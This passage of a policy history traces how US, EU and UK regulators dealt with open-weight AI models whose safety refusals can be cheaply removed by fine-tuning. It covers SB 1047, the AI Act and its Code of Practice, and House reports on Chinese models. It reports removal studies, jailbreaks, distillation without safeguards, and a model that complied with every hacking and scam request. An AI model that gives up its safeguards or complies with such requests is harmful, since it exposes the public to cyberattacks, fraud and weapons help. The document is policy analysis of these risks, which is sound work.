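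A "post-training modification" was defined as any change to a finished model's capabilities, with listed examples including fine-tuning and "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse". A "covered model derivative" was a copy of the model, either unmodified or modified too little to count as a new model. The original developer had to provide reasonable assurance that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and could not release the model if either did.

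Under SB 1047, the amount of further training determined when someone other than the original developer became responsible for a model. The June version set the minimum at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the threshold for a new model. In August, Wiener replaced it with $10 million worth of computing, a figure that no agency could change, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Anyone who spent less on fine-tuning had no duties under the bill.

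Suppose a company spends $150 million training a model and publishes the weights. One person runs an exact copy, another pays $200 to remove the refusals, and a start-up spends $12 million adapting the model to its own purposes. The start-up would have become a developer with its own duties, but the original company would have remained responsible for the other two copies. Because $200 is far below the $10 million threshold, the original developer would have remained responsible for safety removal at anything like the published prices.

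An earlier version, set out by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, stated more directly that a hazardous capability counted even if it would appear only after fine-tuning. Under either version, a developer would have had to judge a model by what a hostile user could turn it into, the testing rule that the fragility argument supports best.

The Assembly committee's staff doubted that developers could meet the June standard. According to leaked specifications, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens of text. OpenAI's documentation suggested that 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, begin to change a model's behaviour, which is one part in 65 million of that training text. The bill would nevertheless have held the developer responsible for changes made with up to 30% of the computing threshold. The staff's evidence that a little training changes a model's behaviour was OpenAI's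 guidance to its customers, not a removal study. That guidance does not show that such training can make a model stop refusing, as Qi and colleagues had shown. Elsewhere in the analysis, the staff wrote without a source that people can easily alter open tools.

Legislators also found it hard to draft the bill's marginal-risk clause. At first, a capability counted only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. Staff thought this too generous to developers, since the maker of a robot that stabbed people could argue that a knife would have caused the same harm. They narrowed the exception to information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, but admitted that this did not account for information that had reached the internet from another advanced AI model. The baseline for marginal risk could therefore still rise as models added to what was public.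 California's later and milder law on frontier models, SB 53 of 2025, excludes only information available from a source other than such a model.

### The objections and the veto

The California Chamber of Commerce complained that developers "may be held liable for downstream uses over which they have no control". It wanted liability to fall on the user who intended the harm. It also objected to the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, which developers cannot do to a copy on someone else's computer. The June amendments limited that duty to copies the developer controls.

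Fear of a "kill switch" persisted after the provision was removed. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned in Fortune in August that a kill switch would discourage people from building on open models and harm university research, which depends on them. Brooks (2024), in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, wrote that the bill might unintentionally suppress the release of open models and cripple the independent researchers and small businesses that use them. Brooks was head of public policy at Stability AI, whose image generator, Stable Diffusion, had already produced the clearest evidence of harm from open weights.

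The objection about liability was the stronger one. No developer had a safeguard that reliably survived modification, so none could meet the duty by promising that its model's refusals would hold. A developer would have had to show that even a copy with its safeguards removed could not help cause a catastrophe, or else keep the weights private. Showing this would have been tedious but possible for a weak model. The bill would have amounted to a ban on open release of dangerous models, and its supporters could reasonably say that was the purpose. The August amendments softened the duty from reasonable assurance to reasonable care, leaving courts to decide how much a company should do about modifications it can foresee but not prevent.

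Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even basic functions, without considering whether a system was used in a risky setting. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting but insisted that any rule rest on "empirical evidence and science".

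Newsom mentioned neither open weights nor the removal of safeguards, although both were relevant to his first objection. Small models are the easiest to alter, as Volkov had shown, and to run privately. The objection supports covering more models than the bill did, but he vetoed it. In a later analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised his position as a concern with "the evidence dilemma", the choice between acting on thin evidence and acting too late.

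### Congress turns to Chinese models

Blumenthal and Hawley's Senate subcommittee held another hearing on AI on 17 September 2024, twelve days before the veto. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, testified that the company's newest model, which was hosted rather than open-weight, could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. Saunders and the other witnesses, including former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, were concerned mostly with secrecy inside AI companies and with protecting employees who report dangers.

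A bipartisan House task force devoted a chapter to open models in the report it published that December. The task force found limited evidence for restricting them. It recommended that the government keep monitoring the risks, concentrate on demonstrable harms, and consider attackers' actual resources when judging weapons threats. NTIA had taken nearly the same position five months earlier.

R1 raised a different concern in Congress. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that DeepSeek's website and app gave Beijing a direct channel for gathering intelligence on Americans, according to CyberScoop. The committee also thought it highly likely that DeepSeek had built its model by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. It recommended tightening export controls, dealing with the risks of Chinese models and preparing for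 strategic surprise, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool*. The data complaint applies to DeepSeek's hosted service. A company that runs the downloaded weights on its own machines need not send DeepSeek anything, so on this point open weights are safer.

By 2026, distillation dominated the discussion. On 16 April the same committee held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, testified that "Chinese distillation attacks have become more common and more sophisticated". He noted that the model underlying R1 often identified itself as ChatGPT, which he took as a sign of how much DeepSeek had copied. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told members that "China is pursuing a full-stack approach to AI development", from chips to applications. According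 to Chan (2026), Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence.

Two weeks later the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, began a joint investigation of American companies that use Chinese models. They were concerned that Chinese developers extract abilities from American models and repackage them without the original safeguards, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation Into National Security Risks* (2026).

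Distillation can also produce a model without safeguards, but by a different process from removal. A rival can copy a hosted model's abilities by training another model on its answers, and may never train the copy to refuse. Keeping the weights private does not prevent this. If distillation works as well as the chairmen fear, a hosted model's abilities can spread without its safeguards in a copy its developer cannot recall, so hosting offers less containment than the fragility argument assumes.

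Other critics of Chinese models compared how often Chinese and American models refuse harmful requests. In August, CNAS (2026) called the safeguards on Chinese models "consistently weak". It cited CAISI tests in which one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. This difference matters to a company choosing a model for its customers, but much less to an attacker, who could remove the refusals from an American open-weight model.

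### The House report of November 2026

Garbarino and Moolenaar published their findings on 20 November 2026. In the foreword they discuss the latest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, and write that "safeguards can be stripped away for a few thousand dollars in compute" because the weights are public. They name no study there. That is more than ten times Palisade's "under $200", but the models have also grown. CNAS (2026) puts GLM-5, an earlier model in the series, at 744 billion parameters, over ten times the size of the largest Llama 2. If the cost of removing safeguards grows roughly in proportion to model size, $200 becomes about $2,000, which makes the chairmen's figure plausible but does not show where it came from.

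The chairmen had less support for suggesting that the safeguards kept hackers from using this model. In The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive hacking tasks. Anthropic found that simple techniques got around the model's safeguards. A hacker would therefore have had little reason to spend a few thousand dollars removing them.

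The evidence about hacking ability is more worrying. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had seen from an open model. In Anthropic's tests, it built working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) used this comparison to argue that Chinese models no longer trail safely behind in cybersecurity. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, but CAISI's parent agency also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, about four months behind the American leaders.

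The chairmen also describe a case of actual harm. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using an open-source hacking tool from China powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek also sells hosted access to its models, so the case does not show that downloadable weights made the attack possible.

The committees made 12 recommendations, including banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stopping federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them, as Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reported. The ban would extend a Department of Homeland Security order that already keeps DeepSeek out of civilian agencies.

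The chairmen also want a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power, shared evaluation facilities and lawful access to leading American models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. They found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that the United States has no equivalent. Anysphere, for example, built its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. It told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

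The removal finding complicates the case for this programme, because anyone could strip the safeguards from a capable American model as cheaply as from GLM-5.3, and its developer could not recall it either. Replacing Chinese models would reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers and the danger of hidden flaws or political influence, which are the chairmen's main concerns. It would not reduce misuse by hostile users unless the American models were less dangerous after alteration. Other members of Congress are pursuing the same replacement. A bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

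### The White House and open weights

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model lost its legal effect, and developers no longer had to report on models above the 10²⁶ threshold. The NTIA recommendations that the order had commissioned were advisory, so there was nothing in them to repeal.

The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, adopted half of what NTIA had recommended. It praises open models as useful to start-ups, to researchers, and to companies and governments with data too sensitive to send to a provider. It also says it would be strategically valuable for American models to become the world's standard. It leaves the decision to release weights to the developer and directs NTIA to bring people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open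 models. The passage on open models does not mention the removal of safeguards, but elsewhere the plan asks CAISI to evaluate leading models for national-security risks and to examine Chinese models.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order on the security risks of AI models that lets the government examine certain models during the 30 days before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the testing framework the White House showed companies on 4 August leaves out American open-weight models. Developers submit models voluntarily, and only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking ability qualify. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, drew on American media to report in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that an open-weight model might still face review later if it made a breakthrough.

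The practical case for the exemption is that the best American closed models are stronger, and NTIA had wanted officials to test closed models first as a guide to what open ones would soon be able to do. As protection against a bad release, though, the framework has its priorities backwards, because it exempts the models that developers cannot withdraw.

Open-weight AI was also missing from the White House's list of 15 technologies critical to national security that August, as Stan (2026) noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*. Officials have been more active against Chinese models, but mostly through persuasion. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*,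 Hindustan Times). Airbnb replied that it used only a few Chinese models, all open and run by approved American providers.

Companies lobbied to keep it that way. More than 200 organisations signed Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they cited no research for this and denied that it justified a prohibition. They argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that protections should address "real and demonstrated harms". The signatories included Meta, Google and Nvidia. OpenAI also signed, although it had told NTIA in 2024 that it could not have disrupted state-linked hackers if it had released its weights. It has since released the weights of gpt-oss.

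The letter's demand for demonstrated harm is stricter than NTIA's test, which allowed action on risks once they crossed a threshold. The letter's standard would rule out early action even against a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

Proposals from outside government tried to combine open release with some control. Simon Hedlin, writing in Tech Policy Press, linked to a Financial Times article to support his point that users can often easily remove safeguards. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, concluded that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed protecting leading companies from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on security. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on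 a regular schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. The paper acknowledges that the range of models strong enough to beat Chinese ones and safe enough to publish may be narrow. The size of that range depends on whether evaluators remove a model's refusals before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Toh and Jain, of the SAFE AI Foundation, cited the removal studies and drew a much stricter conclusion. They proposed sorting AI systems into three tiers and keeping the weights of the most capable tier private. A model with removable safeguards would get the narrowest access its tier allows, or move up a tier until its developer supplied better evidence. Since testers have broken nearly every refusal-based safeguard they have tried to break, this rule would count against almost any open-weight model, including many that could do little harm.

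### What survived of NTIA's advice

The government kept the parts of NTIA's plan for supporting open models and testing AI systems. It has done much less to connect test results to decisions about releasing weights.

| NTIA's advice in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test leading closed models as a guide to what open ones will do | Survives as voluntary testing before release |
| Set criteria for testing some models before their weights come out | American open-weight models exempt for now |
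| Build federal capacity to evaluate models | Survives at CAISI, including tests of Chinese open models |
| Set thresholds that would prompt action | An unpublished framework for closed models with advanced hacking ability |
| Keep the option of restricting some weights | Still possible, but unused for American releases |
| Support open models | Expanded in the AI Action Plan |

Public reporting on risk is still so patchy that in June CNAS called for the Commerce Department to publish assessments of Chinese models within 72 hours. Faster assessments would help companies decide whether to install a model and defenders decide which flaws to repair first, but attackers could still download the weights in the meantime.

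More importantly, officials have not said publicly what result would make them ask an American developer to hold back its weights. NTIA had wanted them to settle such questions in advance. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Xinhua, that companies and the White House may disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means even for closed models.

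## The European debate, 2023–2026

Unlike the United States, the European Union tied safety assessments to release. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, exempts most open models from some paperwork but holds the most capable ones to the same safety requirements as hosted models. The Act's code of practice lists fine-tuning attacks among the threats a developer's safeguards should withstand. In the United Kingdom, government researchers reached similar technical conclusions, but Parliament has passed no comparable law.

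### The exemption and where it ends

The Act has separate rules for "general-purpose AI models", which can competently perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever puts the model on the European market under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge, so giving the weights away does not avoid them.

*Article 53* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's version updated to July 2026, exempts developers of open models from keeping technical documentation for regulators and from supplying it to companies that build on the model. A model qualifies if its licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute it, and if its developer publishes the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The accountancy firm BDO adds in *Navigating the AI Act* that such developers based outside the EU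 need not appoint a representative there.

EU lawmakers explain the exemption in the Act's recitals, the numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for a law. In Recital 102 they write that openly licensed software and models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and that publishing the weights and related information ensures a high level of transparency. This transparency makes some of the paperwork unnecessary, but a published model does not necessarily reveal what data its developer used. Even exempt developers must therefore have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, as lawmakers explain in Recital 104.

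A transparent model can be as harmful as a secret one, so this reasoning has no bearing on how dangerous a model is. The exemption therefore does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. Insurance Journal (2025) summarised the further duties of these models' developers when the Commission published its guidelines in July 2025.

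| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model, open licence | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, for developers based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating the model and reducing systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
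| Reporting serious incidents, protecting against theft | No | No | Yes |

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. The Commission can also designate models below that line. Training the largest Llama 2 took roughly a twelfth of the European threshold, so most of the early removal experiments involved models that the Act would not presume to pose systemic risk. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on Hugging Face, explains that the threshold covers only models near the frontier and includes one of Mistral's among its examples.

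Publishing a model's weights is not enough to qualify for the open-source exemption. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, in *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*, a licence fails the Commission's test if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires companies above a certain number of users to get another licence. Meta attaches conditions to its Llama models, so it may have to complete the full paperwork for them even though most people call them open.

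### What the negotiators wrote about removal

The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. When the European Parliament pushed for them in 2023, developers of open models objected. In *Grassroots innovation in open models*, Stability AI argued that a company with a compliance department could meet the proposed duties but that the independent researchers and everyday developers behind thousands of open models could not. It predicted a "significant chilling effect" and a setback for AI safety. EleutherAI, which later helped run the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, joined other open-source groups in a similar paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, which argued that open access lets academics, regulators and the public examine models and supports research on bias, safety and security.

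In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models. France had a national developer to protect in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. In December, the negotiators agreed on light duties for ordinary models and heavier ones for the most advanced.

Four of the removal studies had come out in October, in time for the negotiators to use them, but mostly too late for the drafters of Biden's order. It is hard to establish whether the negotiators did, because the Parliament, the member states and the Commission negotiate the final text of EU laws in private. They cited no research in the text they agreed, and mentioned the removal of safeguards only in general terms. Recital 110 lists "release and distribution strategies, the potential to remove guardrails and other factors" among the influences on systemic risk, alongside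 a model's autonomy, reliability and access to tools. The lawmakers gave no example of removal, no price for it and no indication of how much the potential for it should count.

The same recital refers to dangers that "international approaches have so far identified", including weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of human control. Biden's order, signed less than six weeks before the deal, covers the same three dangers and also mentions the removal of safeguards. The overlap suggests that the negotiators drew on official documents of this kind, though not necessarily on the order itself.

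Lawmakers dealt with the irreversibility of release in Recital 112 of the AI Act. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, which can be before training ends. The recital describes early notice as especially important for planned open-source releases, because after release the necessary measures "may be more difficult to implement". Early notice was a reasonable precaution even without the removal studies, because copies of a model spread whether or not anyone alters them.

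### The Code of Practice and released weights

Lawmakers left the details to a code of practice, and the European Commission appointed independent experts to write it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs responsible for the safety chapter, had told American senators in July 2023 that anyone could cheaply adapt a released model to a harmful purpose. The Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but developers of systemic-risk models who don't sign it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the Act.

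Signatories promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how they plan to release the model. This is the clearest use in any European text of the finding that safeguards can be removed. A signatory that hosts its model can meet this commitment partly by screening fine-tuning data and watching for abuse. A signatory that publishes weights can do neither, so its safeguards would have to keep working after others modify the model.

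The clause requires only safeguards that are appropriate to the risk, so it does not amount to a ban on open weights. A signatory with a weak model could conclude that its risks are acceptable without safeguards. If a model is dangerous without its refusals, its developer has to find some other protection or keep the weights private. The Code's examples of safeguards include "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially" and filtering the training data. However, the filtering it describes is meant to prevent bad tendencies, such as misleading accounts of a model's own reasoning, and research so far suggests that filtering works better against specialised knowledge than against tendencies.

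Several other commitments in the Code bear on altered copies:

- Before release, signatories decide whether the risks are acceptable and leave a safety margin for the possibility that someone will circumvent or deactivate the safeguards.
- They report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, comparing the risks with safeguards in place to the risks when testers draw out everything the model can do.
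- They give independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already judged safe.
- After release, they gather information about how people use the model. Suggested methods include watching software repositories, known malware and public forums.

Together these commitments come close to the test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, in which a developer judges a model by what a hostile user could turn it into. But each signatory defines its own risk levels and justifies them to the AI Office, so two companies could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite decisions. The commitment to "withdraw, or recall" a model whose risks prove unacceptable is also much weaker for open weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

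Signatories to the Code must normally protect a model's weights from theft, but they are exempt if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. There is little reason to guard a model's weights once a better model is public, but this means each strong open release exempts more closed models. Given the gaps between open and closed models measured in 2026, the duty could lapse for a hosted model within a few months of its launch.

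### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who strips the refusals from a model and uploads the result has arguably developed a new model and put it on the market. If the Act treated everyone who fine-tunes a model as a provider, thousands of hobbyists and small companies would have to comply with it. According to BDO, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 make a person who modifies a model the provider of the result if the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

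Safety removal falls far below that threshold. Removing the refusals from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 cost under $200, while a third of its pretraining would have cost roughly $220,000.

Suppose a European company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and publishes the weights. The line is about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

| Who modifies the model | Computing used | Provider of the new version? |
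|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist who removes the refusals | A tiny fraction of a percent of the original | No |
| A laboratory that adds specialist biology data | 10²⁴ operations, 5% of the original | No |
| A start-up that largely retrains it | 8 × 10²⁴ operations, 40% of the original | Yes |

California's SB 1047 also set a compute threshold, but it would have made the original developer responsible for copies below it, including those without safeguards. The European rules cover such copies mainly through what the original developer must foresee before release and monitor afterwards. This is easier on developers, who cannot control what strangers do with their models, but it means nobody has a provider's duties for the stripped copy itself.

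The laboratory is the more difficult case. Its version could have a dangerous ability that the original lacked, a risk the Johns Hopkins centre warned NTIA about after outsiders fine-tuned the Evo model on viral data. The original developer might not have foreseen this, and 5% of the computing is too little to make the laboratory a provider. The amount of computing is easy to measure but is a poor guide to what a modification adds. A test based on new capabilities would cover this case, but a small company would then have to evaluate its model just to learn whether the law applied to it.

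### Signatures and enforcement

The European Commission's list of signatories includes several European developers known for open models, including Mistral AI, Black Forest Labs and Pleias. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have also signed, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Their models are among those that outsiders have most often downloaded and altered, so the promise about fine-tuning attacks does not bind the developers for whom it would matter most. They must still comply with the Act if their models cross the threshold and are on the European market.

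The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. To be useful for open weights, these powers must be used before release. But the Code requires signatories to give the AI Office their risk report only by the time they put the model on the market, and the Office can allow up to 15 more business days for the full version. The Office may therefore not see the complete assessment until copies are already spreading.

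Bengio and the other chairs doubted that the Office had enough staff. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they called for 100 people in its safety unit and 200 across the team implementing the Act. They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years as training runs grow. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or base it partly on capabilities. If it does neither, the heavier duties will gradually spread to the smaller open-model developers whom the exemption was meant to protect.

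### The United Kingdom

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee held an inquiry into large language models in 2023 and reported in February 2024, the month NTIA opened its consultation. The committee considered the uncontrolled spread of highly capable open models a credible security risk, but thought an outright ban would be disproportionate and probably ineffective. It wanted the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to develop ways of tracking models after release. It also urged ministers to protect competition and to guard against large companies shaping regulation in their own favour. The committee's position was close to the one NTIA took five months later.

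The UK AI Security Institute regards open-weight models as "the lifeblood of open research and innovation" but says that no current method offers hard guarantees of safety. Its 2025 post describes several technical options, including filtering training data, auditing models with full access to the weights, and limiting or slowing distribution. A developer can release a model in stages and monitor each one, check who its users are, or stop downloads and offer a safer replacement. It can also withhold the weights of a high-risk model entirely.

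The institute acknowledges that a content filter supplied with open weights protects mainly against accidents and unskilled misuse. It says markers hidden in the weights could help investigators trace a model's origin, but a determined person can get around them. Its ratings of each technique are its researchers' best guesses.

The list resembles the Code's, but the institute can only advise. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, expected the government to introduce an AI bill in 2025 that would probably mirror parts of the EU's law. The government's September 2026 update on AI policy listed no bill on the most advanced models.

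### Tiered release and the case for openness

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), by the same three researchers, is the fullest European proposal for open weights. It argues that a model's openness should depend on demonstrated safety, not on a general choice between open and closed models. Most models would remain freely available. If a model crossed a set risk threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, as with medical databases such as UK Biobank. Other users could work with it in a "sandbox", a controlled environment that does not give them access to the weights. A model that did not qualify even for this restricted access would stay closed.

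Instead of proposing specific thresholds, they want AI safety institutes to set them with specialists in fields such as biosecurity, because formal international standards take too long. They also propose that the EU's AI Office develop methods for evaluating open models, so that these models face the same strict scrutiny as equally capable closed ones.

Their argument relies on the removal of safeguards, but they draw on little of the research about it. To support the point that well-meaning users can weaken safeguards by accident, they cite a conference poster on the durability of guardrails rather than the 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues. They also describe the tamper-resistance method TAR as promising, although broader tests had already broken it. In a later opinion article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan and colleagues acknowledge such criticism but think it too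 early to dismiss the approach. They add that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with refusals removed appeared after its release, even though OpenAI had tested it carefully.

The researchers' best evidence concerns the lack of common rules. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its hosted model Opus 4 as potentially helpful for making weapons. DeepSeek then published an updated R1 that had few constraints and scored higher on an index of general capability. The researchers admit that the comparison is imperfect because general scores do not measure help with weapons, but it still shows why one company's caution may achieve little. They also note that Chinese researchers reportedly used Meta's Llama for military purposes that its licence forbade, which suggests that licence terms cannot replace control over the weights.

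Verified access stops working if the weights leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did. Medical databases also depend on trusted users, but a single leaked copy of a model lets anyone run it. The sandbox avoids this problem by keeping the weights on a controlled machine, so for most purposes its users are working with a hosted model that they can study more closely.

European supporters of openness make economic and political arguments as well as scientific ones. Özcan and colleagues report that Mistral presents open models as a route to French technological sovereignty, and they cite estimates that open source is worth €65–95 billion a year to the EU economy. Those estimates cover open source in general, and the researchers concede that evidence on open-weight AI is limited.

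In 2023, Stability AI objected to duties that only large companies could meet. That objection is much weaker now, because ordinary open models are exempt from much of the paperwork, people who fine-tune them rarely become providers, and the Code allows smaller companies simpler reporting. It still applies to a company like Mistral, which is much smaller than Google but has trained a model near the frontier. According to Özcan and colleagues, before the Code Mistral had published a method for moderating users' input but no tests of dangerous capabilities. Signing the Code committed it to considerably more work.

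### How the EU's reasoning differs from NTIA's

NTIA and the EU accepted the same technical claim but treated uncertainty about harm differently. NTIA applied its marginal-risk test, found the evidence insufficient and advised against restricting the weights. Under the Code, a developer may release a model with systemic risk only after concluding that its risks are acceptable. Signatories also recognise the "Precautionary Principle" where scientific data do not allow a complete assessment, so uncertainty counts against release.

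The European approach suits a dangerous model better because it requires a decision before the weights are released. But the company that wants to release the model makes the initial judgement, whereas NTIA had proposed that government officials set the thresholds.

The Code also measures risk differently from a marginal-risk test, in which the baseline rises as other models improve. Its risk levels must be measurable and based on what a model can do, so a series of small improvements would eventually cross one of them, whatever other models were available. However, the definition of systemic risk still involves comparison, because it covers only dangers specific to the most advanced models. A developer above the threshold can try to show that its model exceptionally presents no such risk, and the chairs wanted the duties to apply only at the frontier of capability.

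An open-weight model that trails the best hosted model by six months might escape on that reading, but it could be the first model of its ability that people can run without refusals or monitoring. The recital on guardrails gives the Commission grounds to count this against the model, but the lawmakers did not say whether the fact that guardrails can be removed can make up for a modest lag in capability.
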